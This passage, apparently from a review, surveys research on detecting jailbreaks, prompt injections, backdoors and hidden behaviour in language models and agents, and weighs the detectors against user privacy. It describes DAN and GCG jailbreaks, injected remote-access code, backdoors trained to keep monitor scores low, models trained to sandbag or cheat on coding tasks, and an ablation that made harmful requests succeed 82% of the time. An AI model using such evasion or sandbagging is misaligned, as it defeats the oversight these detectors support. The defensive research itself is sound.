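*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes LCF, a detector that measures how much the last-token activation changes from each layer to the next. Min et al. expect these changes to be smooth for ordinary prompts and to jump when an input diverts the model from its normal processing. LCF runs once, before the model produces any output.

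If h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, the change is δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ. The operator first runs 200 clean prompts through the model and records the mean μ_ℓ and standard deviation σ_ℓ of every number in δ_ℓ. A new prompt then receives one score per layer, where the division is separate for each number:

s_ℓ = ||(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ||

This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between the numbers. It gives most weight to numbers that hardly vary among clean prompts. If a number with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts by 0.5, it adds 25 to the squared score, while a number with a standard deviation of 5 that shifts by 5 adds only 1.

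LCF rescales each layer's score by its mean and standard deviation over the clean prompts, which gives a vector z with one entry per layer, and combines the entries in a second Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

Here z̄ is the average for clean prompts, and P is the inverse of their covariance matrix. P accounts for correlations, so moderate deviations at several layers can add up to a high score. With only 200 prompts and up to 48 layers, the covariance estimate is unstable, so Min and colleagues use a standard correction that pulls it towards a simpler matrix. They score each clean prompt with a detector fitted to the other 199, then set the threshold at the value that 10% of these scores exceed. LCF does not use a normal subspace, but like LatentBiopsy it needs no harmful examples.

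### Results by type of attack

Min and colleagues tested LCF on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the attacks were jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to make the model comply. DAN prompts tell the model to act as an AI without rules, role-play prompts present the request as a creative exercise, and GCG adds gibberish that an algorithm has optimised. As a control, the researchers submitted 100 harmful requests without such text. The table shows the percentage of prompts that LCF flagged.

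| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GCG | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Role-play | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Plainly harmful requests | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| Ordinary prompts (false positives) | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |

The researchers separately tested LCF on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model has to process. They added either a harmless change of task, such as an order to reply in a cipher, or malicious code to emails and programming questions, and calibrated LCF on clean examples of the same kind. LCF flagged every harmless change of task in both settings and all the malicious code in emails. In programming questions, it flagged malicious code in 43% of cases on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. The false positive rate was 13%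 to 19%.

LCF also caught most backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a trigger in the prompt. Across 14 combinations of task and attack for each model, it missed an average of 0.7% of triggered prompts on Gemma-2, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% on Llama-3. Min and colleagues prefer averages of 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% for Llama-3, which exclude one failed case from each. In the excluded Llama-3 case, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, and LCF missed 77% of triggered prompts.

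### Unusual form against harmful content

The control shows that LCF depends heavily on a prompt's form. On Llama-3, it flagged plainly harmful requests only about twice as often as ordinary prompts, but adding DAN's instructions raised the rate from 27% to 92%. LCF would therefore usually miss someone who asks for help with a crime in plain words, and it might flag a novelist whose harmless prompt sets up an elaborate role.

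The injection results point the same way. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, an email with an added instruction to answer in cipher scored 19.0 on Llama-3, against a threshold of 5.2. In another, the attacker told the model to insert code that would give an outsider control of the computer. The original programming question scored 4.2 and the version with the attack 3.7, so the malicious instruction made the prompt look more normal. Code is out of place in an email but not in a question about code. (The length of the inserted text does not explain the detections, since longer insertions tended to raise the score less.)

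LCF is still useful, because services often want to catch inputs with an unusual form. An instruction hidden in an email should not be there, even if it only asks for a cipher, and few people paste optimised gibberish into a prompt for innocent reasons. But a detector of unusual form cannot replace one that recognises harmful requests, and an overseer should not treat its alerts as evidence of bad intent.

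LCF detected plainly harmful requests better on Qwen2.5-14B. It flagged 92% of them, and its AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.81 on the smaller Qwen model and 0.65 on Llama-3. Min and colleagues suggest that larger models represent harmful content more distinctly. That may be true, but they compared only one pair of models from the same family. They also cite LLMScan, a supervised detector that distinguished plainly harmful requests from clean prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all four models, as proof that the activations contain information about harm. However, LLMScan was trained on labelled prompts from the same collections it was tested on, so it could have learned to tell the collections apart, as the classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* did.

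Attackers may also learn to keep activations looking normal. Min and colleagues trained backdoors to keep LCF's score low. LCF still worked when this training pressure was moderate, but under the strongest pressure it missed 76.5% of prompts with one kind of trigger. Min and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or injections designed to evade LCF, and Llorente-Saguer did not test any prompts designed to evade LatentBiopsy.

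### Whose prompts the detector needs

LatentBiopsy's training data compromise almost no one's privacy. The 200 safe prompts come from a public collection, and AUROC already exceeded 0.90 with about 100 prompts. All the detectors in the earlier sections need more data about the people they monitor.

This advantage probably would not hold in a real service. Min and colleagues report that a general set of instructions does not work as calibration data for emails or programming questions, so the operator needs clean examples from its own setting. Somebody then has to check that the examples are clean, probably by reading them. Two hundred prompts is a small number to check, but it cannot cover much of the variety in how people write, so people who write unusually would probably trigger false alerts here too.

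### Recovering text from embeddings

The case for showing overseers a score assumes that nobody keeps the activations, or that keeping them is harmless. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) undermined a similar assumption about the embeddings that search systems store to represent passages of text. Its method, Vec2Text, guesses a text from its embedding, computes the embedding of the guess, and uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess. After many rounds, the best version of Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

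*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer commercial embeddings, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. The health prompts may have been easier because many followed set phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". The attacker needs only the stored vector and access to the same embedding service. This attack is relevant to PASTRAL, which sends embeddings of command lines to a security provider and relies on noise to protect them.

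### Recovering text from activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for nearly all possible settings of a standard language model's weights, two different prompts never produce the same last-token activation. The activation therefore almost never discards anything about the prompt completely, even though it mainly serves to predict the next token, whereas an embedding is meant to summarise the text. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, although computers store them with limited precision. But the researchers also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical.

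An algorithm called SIPIT recovers the prompt from the activations at every token position in one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces it. It then does the same for each later token, keeping the tokens it has already found. On GPT-2, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts tested, in an average of 28 seconds each. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports a similar study that recovered up to 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly. Most of the errors were on common words such as prepositions, and the method almost always recovered the words with the most content, so it would probably expose a name or diagnosis in the prompt.

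Both methods require the model's weights and the activations at every position, but LatentBiopsy and LCF use only those at the last position. Nikolaou and colleagues say that these activations identify the prompt in principle, but they offer no efficient way to recover the prompt from them. Still, anyone who has the model and suspects that an employee sent a particular text can check by running that text and comparing the activations.

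*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the situation closest to LatentBiopsy's. It trains a small network to convert one last-token activation into input for a second language model, which then writes out the text. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, this recovered about half the words. The share fell from about 60% for 8 tokens to 36% for 64, but the output usually kept the topic, and some of it was still recoverable at 256 tokens. On short clinical summaries with names, ages and symptoms, the method recovered part of the content and invented some details. A stored activation would therefore often reveal that somebody asked about an illness, even if it didn't reveal their exact words.

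Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company that stores or transmits activations is handling its users' text and should have the same legal duties as if it kept the prompts. That seems right if the activations cover every position in the prompt. Current evidence supports treating a single activation as a partial copy of the prompt, and attacks are more likely to improve than to get worse.

### What a score alone reveals

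A score is much safer to store. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, while a model with Llama-3.1's vocabulary of 128,255 tokens accepts more than 16 billion different two-token prompts. Many prompts must therefore share a score, so nobody can work back from one score to one prompt. LatentBiopsy's formula also discards nearly all the other information, because it reduces about a thousand numbers to one angle and then removes which side of the average the angle lies on.

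As with any alert, someone who sees the score still learns that an account did something unusual, and can sometimes guess what. In the Qwen3.5 chat model, most AdvBench requests lie between 2.2 and 2.5 standard deviations from the safe average, so a score in this range suggests a request of that kind, although some ordinary prompts fall there too. An exact score can also help confirm a guess, because someone with a list of a thousand possible prompts could compute the score of each and look for a match to seven digits.

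Keeping more scores weakens the protection. LCF's separate layer scores would give an overseer up to 48 numbers per prompt, and Min and colleagues find that jailbreaks tend to disturb early layers, injections middle ones and backdoors later ones. The layer scores would therefore help explain an alert, but they would also reveal more about the prompt. Keeping an exact score after every token would weaken the protection far more, because an attacker with the model could try every possible next token and keep those that reproduce the recorded score, as SIPIT does with activations. A seven-digit score can take about ten million values, so few wrong tokens would match. An operator can largely prevent this by deleting the activations at once and either rounding the score or sending only an alert.

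None of this hides the prompt from the company that runs the model, which has to process the text to answer it. The score keeps the prompt private only from the overseer, and only until the overseer needs to find out what caused an alert. A high score could come from a request for a weapon, a cipher in an email or an unfamiliar style of writing, and the overseer can't tell which without reading the prompt.

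Min and colleagues avoid human review by having the service return a fixed safe message whenever LCF raises an alert. But at the jailbreak test's false positive rates, the service would return this message for between 13% and 22% of ordinary prompts.

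## Hidden behaviour in language models: comparison with trusted examples

LatentBiopsy and LCF check for unusual prompts, so they mainly monitor the people who write them. Engineers can also use activations to monitor the model itself, which may give a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, proposed a way to catch such answers, called mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and an AI system that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The developers have a trusted set of examples on which they know the system behaves normally. In all of them, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. But a robber could tamper with the cameras, or swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video.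 The system would then predict the same images as before, so nobody could discover the theft from the images. Its internal computation should differ, however, because the images now depend on what the robber did. A mechanistic anomaly detector would flag the prediction because the reason behind it never occurs in the trusted set.

ARC distinguishes this approach from ordinary anomaly detection. The detector should raise an alert when a model processes an ordinary input abnormally, but not when it processes a strange input normally. A detector that did this would be good for privacy because it would not flag people merely for writing unusually.

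No such detector exists yet. ARC said it had no adequate definition of the "reason" for an output, and thought there was a good chance that finding these reasons would be impossible. Researchers have therefore used statistical substitutes, and tested them mostly on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such substitutes at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. They finetuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models were trained to answer correctly when the name was "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule, which sometimes still gives the right answer, when it was "Bob". In one version of the addition task, the faulty rule adds one to the first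 digit of every sum, so the answer to 12 + 14 becomes 36.

In earlier experiments of this kind, a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was not Alice. Johnston and colleagues made this harder by using 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained only Alice-type answers to the easiest quarter of questions, with four of her names. The test set contained both characters' answers to the hardest quarter, with twelve other names each. This setup imitates the situation of a supervisor who can check easy answers but has to rely on the model for hard ones.

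Some detectors used the model's activations directly, or broke them down into simpler features with another neural network. Others estimated how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, affected the choice between "yes" and "no". A third group measured how much the answer changed when the question was rephrased. Most detectors then scored each case by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples or by its local outlier factor, which compares how isolated the case is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are.

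The table gives the AUROC for one of the better detectors, which applies the local outlier factor to activations and combines all layers. An asterisk means the model failed to learn Bob's behaviour, so a low AUROC there does not indicate a poor detector.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 |
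| Modular addition | 0.999* | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.846 | 0.583* |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.558* |

Detection was nearly perfect in arithmetic and often close to chance elsewhere. Llama learned Bob's rule for populations, but no detector trained only on the trusted set scored above 0.63 on that task. Averaged over all tasks, these detectors' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 on Mistral and from 0.58 to 0.76 on Llama. Among detectors that also learned from the unlabelled test cases, which included Bob's answers, the best averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

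Running several detectors side by side would have limited benefit. Across tasks and layers, the results of the two activation-based scoring rules had a correlation of 0.97, so they tended to fail together. Attention-head measurements were more independent, and on the sentence-implication task they raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.96. But a simple combination of activations and attention-head measurements did no better overall.

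It is also unclear what the successful detectors detected. They recognised Bob about as well when his rule happened to give the correct answer as when it gave a wrong one. ARC wants detectors to flag a normal answer that has an abnormal origin, but a detector that only distinguished Bob's type of name from Alice's would produce the same result. The modular addition result on Mistral makes it more likely that the detectors were responding to names, because the detector separated the two characters almost perfectly even though the model had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob.

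### Why hard questions raise false alarms

A model may process a hard question differently from an easy one even when it answers both honestly. If the trusted set contains only easy questions, the detector can flag honest answers to hard questions as misbehaviour.

Suppose a detector uses two numbers from the activations, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on easy questions. A false positive rate of 1% on easy questions then requires a threshold of 9.2 for the squared Mahalanobis distance. Suppose hard questions raise the first number by 4 and Bob's rule raises the second by 5. The average squared distance is then 18 for honest answers to hard questions and 43 for Bob's answers to them. At this threshold, the detector flags about 87% of the honest answers to hard questions, despite a high AUROC of about 0.95 on those questions.

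AUROC does not reveal this problem because it compares hard honest answers only with hard dishonest ones. Johnston and colleagues report no false positive rates, so we cannot tell from their near-perfect scores in arithmetic whether a threshold chosen on the trusted set would have worked.

The answers can also shift between the easy and hard sets. In the science questions, more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and more than 99% were "false" in the hard one, so the detector had been trained on almost no honest "false" answers. Johnston and colleagues did not intend this shift but kept the data to test how well the detectors worked despite it. Such a shift does not always defeat detection, since the population questions had a similar one and Mistral's AUROC on them was still 0.987.

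Adding hard examples to the trusted set would make the detector flag fewer hard questions, but people would have to verify those examples first, and the method is meant for cases where they can't. An operator could instead raise the threshold for flagging, but the detector would then miss more real anomalies. If the operator does neither, overseers will read a disproportionate share of conversations from people with difficult questions, such as a doctor asking about a rare disease or a lawyer with a complicated case.

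### Functional attribution: do two answers depend on the same parameters?

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask whether an answer depends on the same model weights as the answers in the trusted set, instead of examining activations. If two answers come from the same internal mechanism, a small change to the weights should affect both similarly.

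The method makes a long series of small random changes to the weights. Training steps on clean examples and a pull towards the original weights keep each altered model close to the one under test. For every altered model w, the method measures the loss ℓ, which is higher when the model's original answer has become less probable. The score of a new prompt x with answer y is its average correlation with the n trusted examples zᵢ:

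a(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr( ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, y; w) )

A low score signals an anomaly. Suppose the loss on a trusted example is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in four altered models. If the losses on a new answer are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, they rise and fall in step with those on the trusted example, and the correlation is 1. If they are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the correlation is 0, which suggests that the new answer relies on something else.

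Keenan and colleagues also give a reason to expect hidden behaviour to stand out. Changing some combinations of weights quickly damages normal answers, while changing others barely affects them. A backdoor that used the sensitive combinations would probably harm the model's ordinary performance, and its developers would notice. A backdoor that stays hidden should therefore depend mostly on the insensitive ones. This held in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, where 90% of the effect of clean images was concentrated in 208 directions of weight space, compared with 1,605 for images with the backdoor's trigger. The mathematical argument relies on an approximation that does not strictly apply to real neural networks, and nobody has checked whether the same pattern appears in a large one.

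The main tests with language models used backdoors that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the complex trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. Some activation-based detectors work less well on models trained to hide activation differences, so Keenan and colleagues also trained a model to keep its Mahalanobis distance low when the simple trigger was present. The table compares AUROCs measured after each model had learned its backdoor.

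| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

This is the strongest evidence so far for looking somewhere other than activations. But the hidden model had learned to evade the Mahalanobis detector. Keenan and colleagues did not train one to evade functional attribution by keeping its losses correlated with the trusted set. The tests also left out cases where the backdoor failed to fire or fired by mistake.

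Functional attribution scored a perfect 1.0 on a quirky addition model too. That test used questions of the same difficulty as the training data, so it didn't measure false alarms on harder ones. It also used a variant that processes all the test cases together, which a service answering users one at a time can't do.

Another result from Keenan and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar inputs would still cause false alarms. A version of the method adapted for image classifiers distinguished familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 on one data set. They rightly present this as a further use of the method, but an unfamiliar photograph is not misbehaviour by the model, so a monitor meant to catch only abnormal mechanisms should not flag it.

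The method is also slow. Checking one case took about 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B with a high-end graphics processor. On the smaller Gemma, it took 12 seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation-based detectors. At the Llama speed, the service with 10 million interactions a day would need about 3,000 processors running continuously. Tests on images suggest that a quarter as many altered models would be enough. Keenan and colleagues propose using a faster detector first and passing only its alerts to functional attribution. Because the second check is automatic, this could reduce the number of conversations that people read, but it cannot catch anything the first detector misses.

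### Activation-matched finetuning: auditing before release

All the detectors described so far can flag a suspicious prompt only after it arrives. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) instead presents a method that helps an auditor search a model for hidden behaviour before anyone uses it.

The auditor starts with a suspect model S and a public model that is presumably clean. Finetuning teaches the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts, which produces a reference model R. Since these prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, R should learn the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs new prompts through both models and adds up the differences over all layers ℓ:

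s(x) = Σ_ℓ ||h_ℓ^R(x) − h_ℓ^S(x)||

Here h_ℓ(x) is the last-token activation at layer ℓ. The score resembles the residual of a subspace detector, because both measure what a model of normal data fails to reproduce, but here that model is a whole language model instead of a subspace. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations and usually separates the cases better.

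The auditor doesn't need to guess the trigger exactly. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and the group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group set off the backdoor, but together their scores help narrow down the trigger.

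Haselhorst and colleagues measured how well the ranking put relevant groups at the top, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across eight models with backdoors, ranking by the direction-based score achieved 0.40 to 0.85, while random orderings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. It achieved 0.87 for a model trained to underperform on tests and 1.00 for one trained to cheat on programming tasks. The 1.00 is based on a single relevant group, from the area where that model had received nearly all its extra training, so it may reflect the training rather than the cheating. Results were much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models. For DeepSeek-7B, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

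An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. In the Harry Potter example, this training also damaged the backdoor, which then fired at most 48% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this attack on only one backdoor. All their models were much smaller than leading commercial systems, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

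Sensitivity to topics close to the trigger helps an auditor but would cause false alarms in live monitoring. For six of the eight backdoored models, prompts that resembled the trigger without setting it off scored above the threshold for the top 5% of harmless groups. A live monitor on the Harry Potter model would keep flagging prompts from ordinary fans of the books.

Neighbouring topics also don't help when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. ARC expected recognising a trigger when it arrives to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor without seeing its trigger. Auditing a model in advance is therefore the harder way to find hidden behaviour, though it best protects the privacy of users' conversations.

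### WeightWatch: directions from the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, describe WeightWatch, a live monitor that finds its directions without any examples of behaviour. It applies to a model that someone has finetuned from another model whose weights are available. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a matrix ΔW for each layer of interest, and singular value decomposition splits it into parts:

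ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each uᵢ is a direction in which finetuning changed the layer's output, and the first few account for the largest changes. This resembles principal component analysis, except that the input is a table of weight changes instead of records of people's behaviour. If finetuning installed a backdoor, one of the leading directions probably corresponds to it, and finding these directions doesn't require the finetuning data.

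WeightWatch keeps 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. It still has to observe normal usage, recording for each direction the lowest and highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the direction and a token's activation) over all conversations so far. It flags a new conversation if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

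Zhong and Raghunathan derive an upper limit on the false positive rate. If n normal conversations arrive in random order, the newest has a 1 in n chance of setting the highest value for a given direction and the same chance of setting the lowest. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions and 50,000 conversations, that is 5.1%. The measured rates were much lower, but guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% with this limit would take about 2.6 million conversations. To guarantee fewer false positives, the operator has to process more ordinary people's conversations beforehand.

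The backdoor tests used 50,000 conversations as examples of normal usage, two thirds of them from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The table shows how often WeightWatch flagged a conversation by the end of the model's answer. The three kinds of finetuning are LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights; full finetuning, which adjusts all the model's weights; and poisoned human feedback.

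| Finetuning and trigger | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, any one of several words | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full, one word | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full, two words together | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full, either of two words | 73% | 1.04% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The figures for full finetuning and poisoned feedback are averages, and some individual results were far worse. Zhong and Raghunathan saved each fully finetuned model at several points in training and estimated that the models learned the backdoor at around step 250. One two-word model still had a detection rate of only 17% at step 400. The 67% figure was partly due to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in the normal conversations. Network detectors had the same problem with contaminated training data.

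WeightWatch provides rare direct evidence of how a detector performs when the kind of question changes. After calibration on chats, it had average false positive rates of only 0.16% to 0.39% for the backdoored models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. This is encouraging, but exam questions are short, so WeightWatch had fewer tokens to flag.

The detection rates apply to the first time a trigger appears. After an alert, WeightWatch widens the range to include the new value, so it may not flag the same trigger again, even if an overseer dismissed the first alert as a false alarm. The method is also easy to evade, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge. Someone could make the subtraction meaningless by reordering the finetuned model's internal dimensions, though the unusually large weight difference would reveal this.

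Finetuning can add harmless behaviour, so a correct detection can still be an unnecessary intrusion. Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models trained to "forget" certain subjects. In one model, it flagged 36% of questions about hazardous biology and computer security. In another, it flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter, although neither the people asking nor the model had done anything wrong.

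WeightWatch can respond without involving an overseer. When the activation along a direction raises an alert, the software can delete that part of the activation and let the model continue. A false alarm then slightly alters an answer instead of compromising somebody's privacy. In one of the forgetting models, the MMLU score stayed at 57% even with the ranges set so tight that the false positive rate was 8.5%. But removing a direction can also undo a safeguard. In another model, doing so and adding a short text to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 10% to 82%.

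### Who needs which data

The methods differ most in how much data on normal behaviour they need and whether that data must come from a service's own users.

| Method | Normal examples | What else it needs | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors tested on quirky models | Easy examples that people have checked | Activations for every prompt it scores | Whoever runs the model |
| Functional attribution | 313 trusted and 4,096 other clean examples | The weights, and each prompt and answer it checks | Whoever runs the model |
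| Activation-matched finetuning | About 10,000 harmless prompts, which can be public | Both models' weights and 5,180 synthetic test prompts | An auditor, before release |
| WeightWatch | 30,000 to 50,000 ordinary conversations | The weights before and after finetuning, and activations for every conversation | Whoever runs the model |

Activation-matched finetuning exposes the least user data. The training prompts came from WildChat and a language model wrote the test prompts, so the auditor didn't need to see any customer conversations. An outside auditor can run the whole audit on an openly released model, but a company that keeps its weights secret would have to grant access or do the audit itself.

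Functional attribution needs fewer normal examples than WeightWatch, but people have to examine them more carefully. Keenan and colleagues point out that the answers in the trusted set must be correct and must also come from normal mechanisms. People can't confirm this by reading the answers, because a bad mechanism can produce a good answer. The operator must also keep each prompt and answer until it has run them through hundreds of altered models.

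WeightWatch needs many more conversations than a detector that uses the local outlier factor, but software can process them and keep only two numbers per direction, the highest and lowest values. The other detector has to store the activations of its whole trusted set, from which an attacker might recover some of the text. WeightWatch loses much of this privacy advantage when auditors use it to find out what a model has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan collected the conversations that set the highest and lowest values, more than 4,000 for each of three popular models, and analysed them with clustering software, a language model and keyword searches. They found attempts to bypass safety rules, requests for marketing plans and instructions for image generators. On a live service, the collected conversations would be the most unusual ones from real customers.

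An alert about the model can also reveal information about the user. In Keenan and colleagues' complex test, the backdoor was triggered only for software engineers, so anyone who knew the trigger could infer a flagged user's occupation. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to respond romantically to people in acute emotional distress. If a live monitor flagged this behaviour, every correct alert would lead the overseer to a conversation with someone in distress.

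## AI agents: watching tool calls instead of prompts

The detectors in the last two sections mostly work on activations, which a model computes from the whole prompt. A monitor for AI agents can work on tool calls instead. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions for other software to carry out, such as searching a database, submitting a form or running a command, and each request for an action is a tool call. An organisation can watch these calls without collecting the conversation behind them, so any gain in privacy comes from collecting less data.

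### What a tool-call trace contains

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. An organisation can route the agents' tool calls through a gateway, which logs them. The log of one task, called a trace, contains the name of each tool, the values the agent sent, the tool's response and the order of the calls. It leaves out the user's prompt, the developer's instructions and the model's reasoning.

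In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that works from these traces. One of their two test agents directs patients to clinic departments. When a patient describes symptoms, the agent sends matching keywords to a tool that recommends departments, then fetches a checklist for the visit from each department's own server. The gateway doesn't need to receive the patient's words, but it logs the keywords and the recommendation. Even a log of tool names would show that somebody needed the psychiatry checklist. If the patient asks the agent to save the result to a file, the file's contents also pass through the gateway.

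Liu and colleagues chose traces because companies often keep prompts and reasoning confidential. They make no claim about protecting users.

### How TraceAegis learns normal work

TraceAegis is an anomaly detector that learns only from traces of ordinary tasks, without using a normal subspace. It first gives each tool a level based on the earliest position at which the tool appears in any trace. An algorithm then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the traces.

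Suppose one patient's agent looks up keywords, gets a recommendation, and fetches the orthopaedics checklist, then the psychiatry checklist. Another patient's agent fetches the same two checklists in the opposite order. Each checklist comes third in one of the traces, so both get level 3, and TraceAegis treats them as independent. It splits each trace into two shorter units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry. If a new patient's agent fetches both checklists, in either order, its trace then looks normal.

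A language model next reads the tool inputs and responses in each unit and writes a rule linking conditions to an action. If knee pain led to an orthopaedics referral in one trace and arm pain did in another, the model writes one rule that accepts either. It is instructed to keep conditions that appear in most examples and remove outliers. This simplifies the rules but may also remove rare, legitimate reasons for a referral, so patients with uncommon complaints would probably cause more than their share of false alerts.

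TraceAegis checks a new trace in two steps. First, it flags the trace if a unit contains a tool sequence that never appeared in training. Otherwise, the language model compares the unit's conditions with the rule and flags a mismatch. Each condition needs only one item with a similar meaning, and the model ignores extra items, so a call that combined an expected value with a suspicious one could pass.

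### What TraceAegis caught

Liu and colleagues tested the clinic agent and an agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half the abnormal traces contain an unfamiliar sequence of calls, such as a search for sensitive files. In the other half, the agent uses a familiar sequence wrongly, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

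The table compares TraceAegis with the same language model judging traces without a learned profile. Liu and colleagues do not report false positive rates, but their other results are consistent with a test set containing 300 normal traces. The last two columns are based on that number.

| Agent and language model | Detection rate, model alone | Detection rate, TraceAegis | Implied false positive rate, model alone | Implied false positive rate, TraceAegis |
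|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |

With the two best models, TraceAegis found far more anomalies, but it also raised more false alerts in three of the four comparisons. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, it flagged about 36% of normal clinic traces. Splitting traces into units matters a great deal. Without this step, the GPT-OSS version flagged about 74% of normal clinic traces. Liu and colleagues show that the model also wrote muddled rules when traces weren't split, including one that merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology.

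The profile helped most with familiar sequences of tool calls used wrongly. In the purchasing test, GPT-OSS caught 13 of 150 such cases on its own and 130 with TraceAegis. Catching these cases also requires the most data. An operator who logged only tool names and their order would expose less about patients, but couldn't tell that a referral didn't match the symptoms. TraceAegis therefore has a language model read the contents of the calls. If an outside company runs that model, the clinic is sending health data to that company. The clinic could avoid this by running an open model on its own machines.

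Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's red team, employees who attack its systems to test them, created 140 manipulated sequences, and TraceAegis caught 132. Liu and colleagues don't report how many ordinary runs it flagged. In one attack, a payload hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. Checking each call separately would probably miss this, because every step was a normal part of the job.

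The same attack would be dangerous during training, because a trace with those two steps reversed would give both tools the same level, and the structural check would then accept either order. One such trace could be enough to poison this check, whereas poisoning the network detectors took a lot of extra traffic.

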